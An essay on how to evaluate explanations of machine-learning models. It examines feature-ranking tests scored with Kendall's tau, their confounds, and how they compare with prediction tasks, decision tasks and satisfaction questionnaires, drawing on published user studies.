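The most direct way to measure prior knowledge is to ask for a ranking before showing the explanation. Suppose the participant first ranks the lender's inputs as income, missed payments, debt, age of account, and amount requested. The reference ranking is missed payments, debt, income, amount requested, and age of account. She has three of the ten pairs in the wrong order, so her tau is 0.4. After seeing the chart, she ranks them as missed payments, income, debt, amount requested, and age of account, and her tau rises to 0.8.

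She now has nine pairs right, but she had seven of them right before she saw the chart. At most two are due to the explanation: missed payments above income, and the amount requested above the age of the account. Even those two may not be due to it, since people sometimes improve an answer just by thinking about it again.

A group that ranks the inputs twice without seeing an explanation shows how much people improve on their own. Suppose the average scores are as follows:

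| Group | First ranking | Second ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation between rankings | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| No explanation | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The estimated effect of the explanation is the difference between the two changes:

$$(\bar\tau^{E}_{2} - \bar\tau^{E}_{1}) - (\bar\tau^{N}_{2} - \bar\tau^{N}_{1}) = 0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30$$

$E$ is the group that received an explanation, $N$ is the group that did not, and the subscripts give the first and second rankings. A study that reported only the explanation group's final score would have attributed 0.80 to the explanation.

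The first ranking also reduces the number of participants the study needs. If people's first and second scores have a correlation of $r$, adjusting for the first score removes a share $r^2$ of the variance in the second. In the earlier calculation, the study needed about 260 people per group to detect a difference of 0.10. With a correlation of 0.6, about 170 would be enough.

People who rank the inputs before they see the chart may be reluctant to change their order, or may study the chart with their own answer in mind. The researcher can check for this by having some participants skip the first ranking. Also, someone who scores 0.8 on the first ranking can gain at most 0.2, so an explanation will seem to do little for people who already know the subject.

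The group without an explanation should see everything else that the explanation group sees. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* describes an earlier fraud study with two groups that saw no explanation. Analysts in one saw only the transaction, while those in the other also saw the model's fraud score. With only the first group for comparison, anything analysts learned from the score would have looked like an effect of the explanations.

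When users are professionals, the researcher can also record their beliefs in more detail. The three fraud analysts in *A Case Study* used a spreadsheet to rate how important each input was to each possible reason for a decision, such as a suspicious address. In fraudulent transactions, the six inputs in an explanation had an average rating between 2.05 and 2.21 out of 4, depending on the attribution method. It is hard to tell whether that is high without knowing the average rating of the other 106 inputs.

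For legitimate transactions, the averages were only 1.22 to 1.28. The analysts explained that when nothing is wrong with a transaction, they consider all the inputs about equally important. A ranking test with these analysts would be more informative on legitimate transactions, because they would be less able to answer from a ranking they already had in mind.

### A model that contradicts common sense

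The researcher can also choose a model that people are unlikely to guess. Suppose another lender's model ranks an applicant's inputs in this order: age of account, amount requested, debt, income, missed payments. The participant's first ranking, which put income and missed payments at the top, gets a tau of −0.6 against this order. If she gets 0.8 after seeing the chart, common sense can't explain the higher score.

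Most real models agree with common sense about some pairs of inputs and contradict it about others, and the researcher can score the pairs where they disagree separately. If participants who see no explanation usually rank the inputs in the order income, missed payments, debt, age of account, amount requested, the original loan model contradicts that ranking on three pairs. The participant whose tau rose from 0.4 to 0.8 ended with two of those three right. Someone who ignored the chart and gave the usual ranking would get none right but would still have a tau of 0.4.

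It is safer to choose these pairs from the other group's answers than from each participant's own mistakes, because a participant may not repeat a careless mistake in the second ranking, even without help from an explanation.

A strange model makes low scores harder to interpret, though. The participant may understand that the chart puts missed payments last but not believe it, and so rank them higher. She may also suspect the experimenter is tricking her. But people need explanations partly to notice when a model relies on the wrong things, so researchers should know how well explanations work when the model is surprising. Using both ordinary and strange models would show whether an explanation helps only when it confirms what people already think.

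### Clinicians who changed their rankings

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a preprint from July 2026, also asked participants to rank the model's inputs before and after seeing explanations. The 39 participants were nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. The model, a neural network trained on 284,302 hospital admissions, estimated a patient's risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. It used 55 inputs, including vital signs and laboratory results.

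Each clinician worked through five invented patients, based on real records, all of whom the model considered high-risk. For each patient, they saw a table with 13 of the 55 inputs and ranked the five that they thought most indicated high risk. They then saw three explanations in random order:

- An attribution explanation, computed with Integrated Gradients, showed how much the most important inputs had contributed.
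- A counterfactual explanation showed which inputs would have to change, and how, for the predicted risk to fall below a threshold.
- A rule-based explanation listed conditions that were enough to keep the predicted risk above the threshold, almost regardless of the other inputs.

After each explanation, clinicians could revise their top five inputs if it had changed their minds. The form already contained their previous ranking, so anyone who still agreed with it could move on. The researchers counted how many inputs changed rank each time.

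| Explanation | Average number of rank changes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.81 | 1.44 |
| Rule-based | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Counterfactual | 0.54 | 1.17 |

After adjustment for order, patient and the clinicians' characteristics, attributions led to 0.31 more changes than counterfactuals and 0.24 more than rules. Both differences were statistically significant. At the end of the study, clinicians also said attributions had influenced them most.

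These figures measure how far explanations moved opinions about the patient. They can't show whether clinicians knew which inputs mattered to the model, because the researchers didn't compare the answers with the model's order. The count also ignores whether a change brings a clinician's order closer to the model's. A clinician who swaps two inputs and matches the model's order gets the same count as one who starts with that order and swaps the same two inputs out of place.

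The measure suits the preprint's definition of influence, which is a change in clinicians' views of the patient. But the preprint also claims that the changes demonstrate that explanations can improve clinical decisions, and showing an improvement would have required knowing which rankings were better for the patients.

Pre-filling the form makes the counts harder to interpret. The average across all three types was 0.68 changes, with a standard deviation of 1.30. If the count can't exceed five, those figures imply that clinicians left at least six in ten rankings exactly as they were. Some may have considered the explanation and kept their opinion, while others may have wanted to finish a survey that took 48 minutes on average, and an unchanged form doesn't show which.

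Pre-filling the form probably makes influence look too small. A blank form would make it look too large, because some clinicians would forget their previous order when re-entering all five inputs, and the researchers would count those slips as influence. A group that revised its rankings without seeing explanations would help with both problems, but the preprint has no such group. It reports that the average count was significantly above zero, but a count can't be negative, so even a few idle changes would push the average above zero.

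Pre-filling also affects comparisons between explanations shown for the same patient. Suppose two explanations both point to the patient's breathing rate, and a nurse moves it up after the first one. It is already in place when she sees the second, so that explanation gets a count of zero even if it would have persuaded her by itself. Clinicians did make fewer changes after explanations shown later. The random order spreads this disadvantage evenly over the three types, but the averages still don't measure the effect each explanation would have alone.

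The attribution explanations also displayed more inputs, 5.6 on average, compared with 3.8 in the counterfactuals and 3.8 conditions in the rules. This may explain part of their lead.

The choice of 13 inputs would also affect a ranking test that used these data. The researchers included an input in the table if it appeared in at least one of the study's explanations. If the model's top five inputs were all in the table, someone picking five at random from it would get 38% of them on average, compared with 9% when picking from all 55 inputs. Clinicians therefore had a hint from the table before their first ranking. A better version would use the same inputs for both rankings, include some that the model barely uses, and ask clinicians each time which inputs matter most for this patient and which most affected the model's output.

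### Reading highlighted words

Even people who try to report what an explanation shows may misread it. For text, the usual explanation is a heat map that shades each word according to its attribution. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues tested whether readers interpret the shading as intended. They showed 50 online workers 150 short sentences from English reviews and said that a model had judged each one positive or negative. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one underlined word in each sentence was to the model.

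The shading was random, so it was unrelated to the length or meaning of the words. If people gave longer words higher ratings for the same shade of red, the cause had to be how they read the heat map.

Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area, and then fell. Words with a strong positive or negative meaning got higher ratings than neutral ones. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and rose during the session.

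Some participants knowingly replaced the explanation with their own opinion. One gave a full stop a 3 because they didn't see why it would be important, "even though the AI coded it as red color". This answer breaks premise 2, since the participant read the shading correctly but rated something other than what it showed. Schuff and colleagues think strongly positive and negative words have their effect for the same reason, because people answer the easier question of what would matter to them.

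Of these effects, word length and emotional meaning can change the result of a ranking task because they differ between words in the same sentence. Sentence length and the point in the session are the same for every word in a sentence, so they should not affect the order. Shade matters much more than word length or emotional meaning, so people will probably make most of their mistakes on words with similar shades. This is another reason to treat nearly equal attributions as ties.

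Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 English speakers and real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of emotional meaning appeared only in the first, so it is less certain.

The last study also tested two remedies. One replaced the shading with bars, which were separate from the text and didn't get bigger with longer words. This eliminated the effect of word length. The other adjusted the shades to compensate for expected misreadings. This stopped ratings from drifting during the session but produced a different word-length bias. Most of the other distortions remained with both remedies. Bars are therefore the better choice for a ranking test on text, though they won't stop people from giving their own opinions.

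*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with 100 participants, looked at the shading of adjacent words. Participants rated words in Wikipedia sentences that were shaded at random in one experiment and according to SHAP values in the other. Word length again affected the ratings in both experiments.

With random shading, people's ratings of a moderately shaded word moved towards the shade of the word to its left if the two formed a phrase. In "New York", dark shading on "New" could make "York" seem more important. When the two words didn't form a phrase, the effect reversed, so a dark neighbour made a word seem less important. With SHAP values, the phrase effects came from the word to the right, and went in both directions. These results don't support a simple correction for the influence of neighbouring words.

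Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations of text should show importance word by word. A ranking test can avoid part of the problem by treating a phrase such as "New York" as a single input, with one attribution and one place in the reference ranking. Participants then don't have to divide the phrase's importance between its words.

### Reading SHAP charts

Loan models and house-price models take named inputs rather than sentences, and their explanations usually appear as charts. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared three common types of chart in two experiments with 546 participants in total. A bar chart gives each input its own bar. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction for a particular house. A force plot puts all the inputs on one horizontal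 strip, with those that raise the price on one side and those that lower it on the other.

The charts explained a model that predicted house prices in Boston from 12 inputs. Each participant saw two of the three types, one for each of two houses, and used each chart to answer nine questions. Two questions asked whether an input was among the most important, four were about the direction of an input's effect, and three were about the combined effect of several inputs. The results of the first experiment's regression correspond to these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant:

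| Chart | Most important inputs | Direction | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 87% | 44% | 49% |
| Waterfall plot | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Force plot | 77% | 44% | 40% |

Bar charts and waterfall plots did about equally well, although waterfall plots are designed to show how the contributions add up. Force plots did worse, mainly when participants saw them before either of the other charts. In the second experiment, Collaris and colleagues redesigned the waterfall and force plots to make them more intuitive, but this made little difference.

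The quiz questions about the most important inputs are closest to a ranking task, and most people could answer them from a bar chart. Researchers who use bar charts can therefore expect fairly few mistakes in reading which inputs rank highest. But because people could see the chart during the quiz, their answers show that they can find the top inputs, not that they would remember them. The same limit applies to ranking tasks done with the chart on screen.

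Scores on direction were low because most participants answered questions that the chart couldn't answer. Some of these questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if an input increased. A SHAP value describes the input's contribution only at its current value, and this model could respond quite differently to a higher one. (In the linear loan model, the weights would give the direction.) Yet 91% of participants predicted a rise or a fall. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants used common sense, for instance by reasoning that more crime makes a house cheaper. If so, they mistook their own knowledge of the world for something they had read in the chart.

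The researchers asked participants about their familiarity with charts, their cognitive skills and their knowledge of AI. Visual skills and AI knowledge had no significant effect on which chart worked best, even when the researchers combined both experiments. Cognitive skills had small and inconsistent effects. People who reported knowing more about AI scored slightly lower overall.

Collaris and colleagues conclude that users prefer bar charts whatever their skill level. This conclusion is too broad, because participants rated their own skills and all had at least a bachelor's degree. The results may not hold for loan applicants who rarely use charts.

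A researcher can test how well participants read the chart, separately from their prior beliefs, by adding a condition in which the inputs are called A, B, C, D and E. Participants have no prior beliefs about inputs with these names, so any mistakes must come from the chart or from carelessness. Suppose participants average 0.95 with letters and 0.75 when the same bars are labeled with the names of the loan inputs. The chart is then easy enough to read, and the 0.20 drop comes from what participants believe about lenders.

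## Whether a correct ranking shows that an explanation is useful

If the reference ranking is right, and a participant has read the chart correctly, believes it, and learned the order from it, then the first three premises of the argument behind the test hold. Even a perfect tau is no evidence for the fourth premise, that knowing the order helps her do something she needs to do.

### What an order leaves out

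The first loan applicant scored 0.80, and the lender rejects anyone above 0.60. He has to lower his score by 0.20 before he applies again, and any one of these changes would do it:

| Input | Place in the ranking | Change that lowers the score by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1 | One fewer |
| Debt | 2 | $8,000 less |
| Income | 3 | $20,000 more |
| Amount requested | 4 | $10,000 less |
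| Age of account | 5 | 20 years more |

The applicant can't undo a missed payment. The easiest change may be to ask for $5,000 instead of $15,000, although the amount requested is only fourth in the ranking. Exact attributions could also mislead him. The amount requested contributed 0.10, and he might take that as the most he could gain by changing it. He could gain more by asking for less than $10,000, because the contribution is measured against the average applicant, who asks for that amount. To plan his next application, he needs the weights and the cut-off, and he can't work out either from the ranking.

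Two models can also have the same ranking of inputs but decide the same case differently. Suppose a second lender uses the same five inputs with weights only three tenths as large, and a constant that keeps the average score at 0.30. Every attribution shrinks to three tenths of its size, so the ranking stays the same for every applicant. This applicant's score is now 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.50, or 0.45, and the second lender accepts him. A participant could rank the inputs perfectly for every applicant, and get all the directions right, without knowing which lender would give this applicant the loan. The first lender would also accept him if it raised its cut-off to 0.85, which would not change any attribution.

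Interactions between inputs cause a different problem. Suppose two other lenders start everyone at 0.30 and reject scores above 0.60. The first adds 0.35 for high debt and 0.35 for a missed payment. The second adds 0.70, but only for applicants with both. For an applicant with both, compared with one who has neither, SHAP gives each input 0.35 at both lenders. If she pays off her debt, her score falls to 0.65 at the first lender, which still rejects her, and to 0.30 at the second, which accepts her.

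### Predicting well and ranking badly

Forward simulation tests more of this knowledge than ranking does. To predict whether the lender will accept someone, a participant needs a rough idea of the direction and size of each input's effect and of the cut-off, and has to put them together. People who rank the inputs well can therefore fail to predict the decision.

A user can also predict a model's decisions well but rank its inputs wrongly. Suppose that applicants' incomes closely follow their postcodes, and that the model uses income and ignores postcode. A loan officer who believes the model goes by postcode may still predict most of its decisions correctly, because postcode tracks income, the model's most important input. She would rank postcode first, although the model ignores it. Her mistake won't affect her predictions until a high earner from a poor district applies. But if she reports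 her belief to a regulator, she will falsely accuse the lender of deciding loans by postcode.

Neither a ranking task nor a task that requires people to use what they know can replace the other, so it would be useful to know how far their results agree in practice. Very few researchers have given both tasks to the same people.

### Ranking features and choosing a path

Most of the evidence comes from research on robots' reward functions. Sanneman and Shah had proposed four measures for this setting, which separate what people know about the features from what they can do with that knowledge. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, tested the measures on people and found that the scores grouped into two components, one for features and weights and another for behaviour. This supports keeping the two kinds of score separate.

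Sanneman and Shah also carried out their planned comparison of explanations, in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Reward functions with more features led to higher workload and poorer understanding. Telling people the reward directly worked well at every level of complexity, although the researchers had expected demonstrations of behaviour to do better in complex settings. However, workload was higher when people received all or nearly all of the reward information. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than anything except direct information, and in complex settings they were also associated with lower workload. A less complete explanation may be better for someone who has other things to do at the same time, even if she could rank the features more accurately after a complete one.

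In a later study, *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023), every participant both ranked features and planned a path. In one experiment, each square of a five-by-five grid carried a reward between −1 and 1, and participants had to collect as much reward as possible on the way from a start square to a goal. On one grid the rewards fell steadily with distance from the best square, and on the other they were random. In the second experiment, participants collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. Each experiment had usable data from 45 participants, who each worked through two scenarios.

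The explanations were heat maps that divided the squares or colours into one to eight groups. The researchers varied the maps' complexity and distortion. Complexity is the amount of information about the squares or colours that the grouping preserves, so it rises as the groups get finer. Distortion is the average squared error of the best possible prediction of the rewards from the groups. To get high distortion at any complexity, the researchers also grouped items by something irrelevant, such as a square's column.

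The ranking score was the overlap score from the 2021 proposal, applied only to pairwise comparisons. For two strict rankings it is a function of tau:

$$FR = \frac{C}{C + 2D} = \frac{1+\tau}{3-\tau}$$

A tau of 0.8 becomes 0.82 and a tau of 0 becomes 0.33. The path score compared the participant's path with the best and the worst possible ones:

$$BD = 1 - \frac{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^H)}{R(\xi^*) - R(\xi^-)}$$

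where $\xi^-$ is the worst path. This repairs the 2021 formula's fault with negative rewards. If the best path earns −10, the worst −30 and the participant's −20, she now scores 0.5 instead of 2.

After each scenario, participants also filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was. The table gives Spearman correlations:

| Task | Ranking score and distortion | Path score and distortion | Workload and complexity |
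|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, rewards by distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smooth rewards | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped rewards | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

On the grids, ranking and path scores both fell as distortion rose. Sanneman and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two scores, but the correlations with distortion limit its possible values. It must have been between 0.42 and 0.80 on the grid with distance-based rewards, and could have been between 0.16 and 0.97 on the random grid. Some of this correlation comes from differences between the maps, since a bad map lowers both scores. It therefore doesn't show that, among people who saw the same map, the better rankers chose better paths.

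With colours, only the ranking score clearly depended on how distorted the heat map was. The researchers offer two reasons. Some participants found the best path by luck, even with a useless map. Also, on the grids the heat map covered the squares people had to cross, whereas with colours they had to work out what the map implied for a separate grid. If the second reason is right, a better map helped people learn what was valuable but not act on it, which a ranking task doesn't require.

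In the combined grid results, the fitted lines with no distortion give a path score of 1.02, about the maximum, but a ranking score of only 0.35, about what guessing would give. People with accurate maps may have planned well and ranked badly. The ranking questions may also have lowered scores, for instance because some squares had equal rewards.

Workload rose with map complexity. Within single tasks, this was clear only on the random grid, but it was significant in both experiments once the researchers combined the two scenarios and allowed for differences between participants. They didn't test workload against either score, so we can't tell from the study whether people who ranked better had to work harder.

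### When a map shows where but not what

Larger experiments have tested whether people can predict a model's output, without asking them to rank its inputs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and tested six attribution methods for images. Participants first saw images with the model's predictions and an attribution map for each, then predicted the model's output for new images without maps. The researchers removed the maps because an explanation can reveal the model's output, which would let people do well without understanding anything.

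Other participants trained without explanations, and the researchers defined usefulness by comparison with them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P(\text{correct after } K \text{ examples with explanations})}{P(\text{correct after the same examples without them})}$$

The researchers then combined the values from three sessions into one score, where 1 means that the explanations made no difference. A control group saw maps that showed whatever was visually striking in the image and did not depend on the model.

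| Images | Six attribution methods | Control maps |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 to 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves | 1.05 to 1.13 | 1.02 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.94 |

Explanations helped most with huskies and wolves, where the model relied on the background instead of the animal. Once a map highlights the snow, the rule is easy to guess. Explanations helped somewhat with leaves, which few people can classify. With the ImageNet photographs, half of which the model had got wrong, no method did better than having no explanation. Standard measures of correctness didn't predict which methods would be useful. A better predictor was how hard people found it to tell what the model was responding to in the highlighted area.

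That difficulty matters for ranking tests on images, because a participant can correctly rank an animal's head above its legs without knowing whether the model responds to the ears or the fur.

Real attribution methods differ in how their maps look as well as in how correct they are, so Colin and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of correctness. Baer and colleagues isolated it in 2026 by using artificial data. They generated curves of 200 points that wandered at random, and added to each a peak or a valley 30 points wide at a random place. Curves with an added peak were Class A, and the rest were Class B. They presented these classes as an AI's decisions but used no actual model, so they knew exactly what every decision depended on. The curves also had chance peaks and valleys of about the same height, which made the added one hard to find without help.

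A heat map marked the stretch of curve that supposedly drove the AI's decision. The researchers shifted it sideways so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right stretch, and each of the 200 participants saw only one of these levels. Participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 training curves, with feedback after each, and then 20 test curves without feedback. They could see the heat map throughout. At the end, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

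| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy on test curves | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was significantly lower with maps that were 70% and 55% correct than with fully correct maps, by 14.6 and 16.5 percentage points. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made hardly any difference, and the researchers could rule out a loss of ten points, which would be two extra errors in 20 trials. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. There seems to be a threshold between 100% and 70%, but the experiment is too coarse to locate it.

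The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many others stayed near chance. With maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct maps reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse at it.

A ranking test would probably have missed much of this. Participants could have ranked the parts of a curve by importance just by reading the heat map, which looked as clear at 55% as at 100%. Someone in the 55% group could have reproduced the displayed order while predicting little better than chance. Even a fully correct map showed only which stretch mattered, and participants still had to discover that a peak meant Class A. Six people in the fully correct group could have passed a ranking test even though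 they described only the highlighting when asked for the AI's pattern.

Among the 23 good predictors in that group, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one, such as the overall trend, and two reported no pattern. The last eleven probably weren't just lucky, because someone guessing has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to match the shape under the highlighting to a class without seeing it as a rule, or they may have known the rule but been unable to express it, since abstract curves are hard to describe. Baer and colleagues treat this part of the results as exploratory. The descriptions aren't rankings, but they are the closest these experiments come to the example of the loan officer who predicts well and is wrong about the reason.

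All four groups saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show how much the correct maps helped. It also can't show whether the bad maps were just uninformative or distracted people from a pattern they might have noticed on their own.

### From predictions to decisions

Predicting a model's output is itself a simplified task, and Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that its results may not carry over to decisions. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

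In the first experiment, 183 people saw a meal's true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or ingredients. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 also saw explanations. When the AI was wrong, those 65 answered correctly 63% of the time with similar meals but only 48% of the time with ingredients. A researcher who had run only the first experiment would have concluded that the type of explanation doesn't matter.

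Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the reason is attention. People can't predict an AI's decision without studying the explanation, but when they make their own decision, they can accept the recommendation and skip the explanation. The same objection applies to ranking tasks, which make people think about the inputs whether or not they otherwise would. The second experiment was also rather artificial, since online workers judged photographs with nothing at stake. Neither explanation was an attribution. But the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

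An experiment from the same year did use attributions. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people bar charts of the most important inputs for two models that predicted the prices of Airbnb listings in New York. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, which made it less accurate. Participants had to pick the more accurate model. Some saw random numbers instead of real importances, as a placebo. The rest saw importances from SHAP or from a ridge or lasso linear model. The "sparse" data had eight more inputs than the "dense" data.

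| Importances shown | Correct choices, dense data | Correct choices, sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

People could have copied the order of the inputs from these charts in any condition, including the placebo. Yet SHAP beat the placebo by only 3 points on the dense data and 9 on the sparse data, and ridge did 13 points worse than the placebo on the sparse data.

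Dinu and colleagues speculate that people shown random numbers relied on another clue on the screen, each model's error for the listing in question, which could explain the 60.2%. Choosing the model with the smaller error would have been right in five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, almost exactly the placebo results. If so, some real explanations distracted people from a better clue. Picking the better of two models is only one use of an explanation, so these results don't rule out other uses.

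Baer and colleagues describe the later evidence, up to 2026, as mixed. In some experiments, explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right. In others, explanations reduced overreliance and improved decisions.

### Where the ranking task is enough

The evidence is mixed partly because whether an explanation is useful depends on its purpose. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) lists five purposes and gives a measure for each. An explanation can help a developer improve a model, teach people something they can apply elsewhere, help them decide when to rely on an AI, recommend actions, or keep users engaged. For every purpose, the paper recommends comparing explanations with one another and with no explanation. It mainly examines whether language models can replace human participants in these comparisons, but the measures also work for people.

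For recommended actions, the measure multiplies whether people follow the advice by how much they gain if they do, and averages the result:

$$M_{ar} = E[\text{Follows} \times \text{Benefit}]$$

Suppose that 10% of rejected applicants would manage to pay off $8,000 of debt and then get the $15,000 loan they wanted, while 50% would settle for a $5,000 loan. Counting only the money lent, advice to pay off debt is worth $1,500 per applicant, and advice to ask for less is worth $2,500. A ranking study would not show this difference, because the reference ranking places debt above the amount requested, and neither value depends on that order.

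Defenders of the ranking task can reply that it was never meant to measure so much, and that it is cheap and isolates one kind of knowledge. Its low cost is a strong argument for choosing it over studies with loan officers and real applications, but a weaker one for choosing it over forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method in one of their scenarios at about $50, for sessions of five to eight minutes. Ranking does give more information per answer, because a participant who ranks five inputs picks one of 120 possible orders, while one who predicts acceptance or rejection picks one of two options.

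A better argument for ranking tasks is that they isolate one part of understanding. When people fail to predict a model, their failure alone doesn't show what they are missing. Baer and colleagues couldn't say why so many participants stayed near chance with fully correct heat maps. Asking those participants to also mark the stretch that mattered would have shown whether they had trouble reading the map or finding the rule. A ranking task is useful for this kind of diagnosis, alongside a task that tests whether people can use what they know.

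If an input that should be irrelevant ranks high, a developer has good reason to inspect the data, but the ranking alone does not fix the problem. Kenny and colleagues describe an experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues in which 70 healthcare professionals edited a model's training data to make it more accurate. One group's dashboard showed SHAP-based importances and decision rules, another's showed information about the dataset and its faults, and a third's showed both. The group with both improved the model most, and the group with only importances and rules improved it least. However, the differences were small, and there was no group without a dashboard.

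Being able to rank the inputs correctly is even less help to a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the model. She needs to notice when this particular decision is wrong while she is concentrating on the applicant. A ranking task directs her attention to the inputs, so her score may overestimate how well she would do this.

The defence works best for an auditor who has to find out whether a model relies on a forbidden input. Her job already requires her to look at the inputs, so the ranking task doesn't make her notice anything she would otherwise ignore. The direction of an input's effect and its cut-offs matter less to her, since a lender barred from using postcodes can't use them in the applicant's favour either. The results for huskies and wolves are encouraging, because detecting reliance on the background is much the same job and the explanations were most useful there. However,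 participants showed this by making predictions, not by ranking inputs.

Plain tau is still the wrong score for the auditor. Suppose we add postcode to the five loan inputs and the model gives it a small weight, enough to rank it fifth, just ahead of the age of the account. A participant who thinks the model ignores postcode ranks it last. That reverses one of 15 pairs and gives a tau of 0.87, the same as for someone who swaps missed payments and debt. But only the first participant has missed that the model uses a forbidden input. A researcher testing explanations for auditors should score the forbidden input separately and let participants answer that the model doesn't use it. The answer key also has to distinguish an input that the model uses from one that is only correlated with it, which some attribution methods don't do.

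Once the auditor has found that postcode affects the scores, the regulator will want to know how many applicants were rejected because of it. That depends on the size of postcode's weight and on how many scores lie close to the cut-off, so the auditor needs more information than the ranking gives.

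## How ranking scores relate to questionnaire ratings

Asking people whether an explanation was useful is quicker than having them rank the model's inputs. A questionnaire takes a minute or two, works for any kind of explanation and needs no reference ranking, so many researchers add one to a task or use one instead of a task. A questionnaire might replace the ranking task if people who rank the inputs well also give high ratings. Otherwise, researchers need to know what each one measures.

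### What the questionnaires ask about

Most questionnaire items concern satisfaction with the explanation, perceived understanding of the model, perceived usefulness, or trust. The ratings are subjective because participants are judging the explanation or themselves. For example, a loan applicant may agree with the statement "I understand how the lender decides" when nobody has checked whether they do.

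Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed a widely used instrument, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. They wrote the items around qualities they found in psychological research on explanation, including sufficient detail, completeness, usefulness and trustworthiness. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a version with eight items and a five-point answer scale, from complete agreement to complete disagreement. Four of the items are:

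- "Through the explanation, I know how the machine learner works."
- "This explanation of how the machine learner works has sufficient detail."
- "This explanation of how the machine learner works seems complete."
- "This explanation of how the machine learner works is useful to my goals."

The first item is about perceived understanding and the last is about perceived usefulness. A user could completely agree with one and completely disagree with the other, and averaging the two answers would make her look neutral.

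Ratings of different qualities tend to be correlated. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated explanations in 30 scenarios, and those who were satisfied also gave high ratings for feasibility, consistency, completeness and trust. Explanations that are good in one way may also be good in others, or people may form one overall impression and answer every question to match it. In the second case, a long questionnaire measures little more than a single question would.

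Trust ratings need separate treatment because more trust isn't always better. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where trust is justified. If a lender's model is unreliable, a good explanation should lower users' trust ratings.

The scales also suit some users better than others. Silva, Schrum and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire partly because they considered the satisfaction scale unsuitable for untrained people. Tambwekar and Gombolay decided against a trust scale by Hoffman and colleagues because it assumes considerable experience with the system. Their participants had about 20 minutes, and many ranking studies are no longer than that.

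### Feeling informed and knowing the order

Suppose one rejected applicant sees the bar chart of the five attributions, and another gets a letter saying that the lender carefully weighed her missed payments, debt, income, amount requested and age of account. The first can rank the inputs correctly and get a tau of 1, but she may still be dissatisfied because she realises she doesn't know the cut-off or what to change. The second may feel well informed because the letter mentions all five inputs and sounds reasonable, but it doesn't help her rank them.

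Both applicants can answer the questionnaire honestly. A rating depends on what the person wanted to know, what she expected to get, and how easy the explanation was to read. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes an experiment by Lage and colleagues in which more complex explanations lowered satisfaction. A chart of 20 attributions lets someone rank more inputs than a chart of three, but she may like it less because it is more complex.

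People also overestimate how well they understand something until they have to explain it, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) studied this illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* According to the summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), users who saw explanations of single predictions overrated their understanding of the model, especially if they weren't experts in the subject, and their ratings fell after they took a test.

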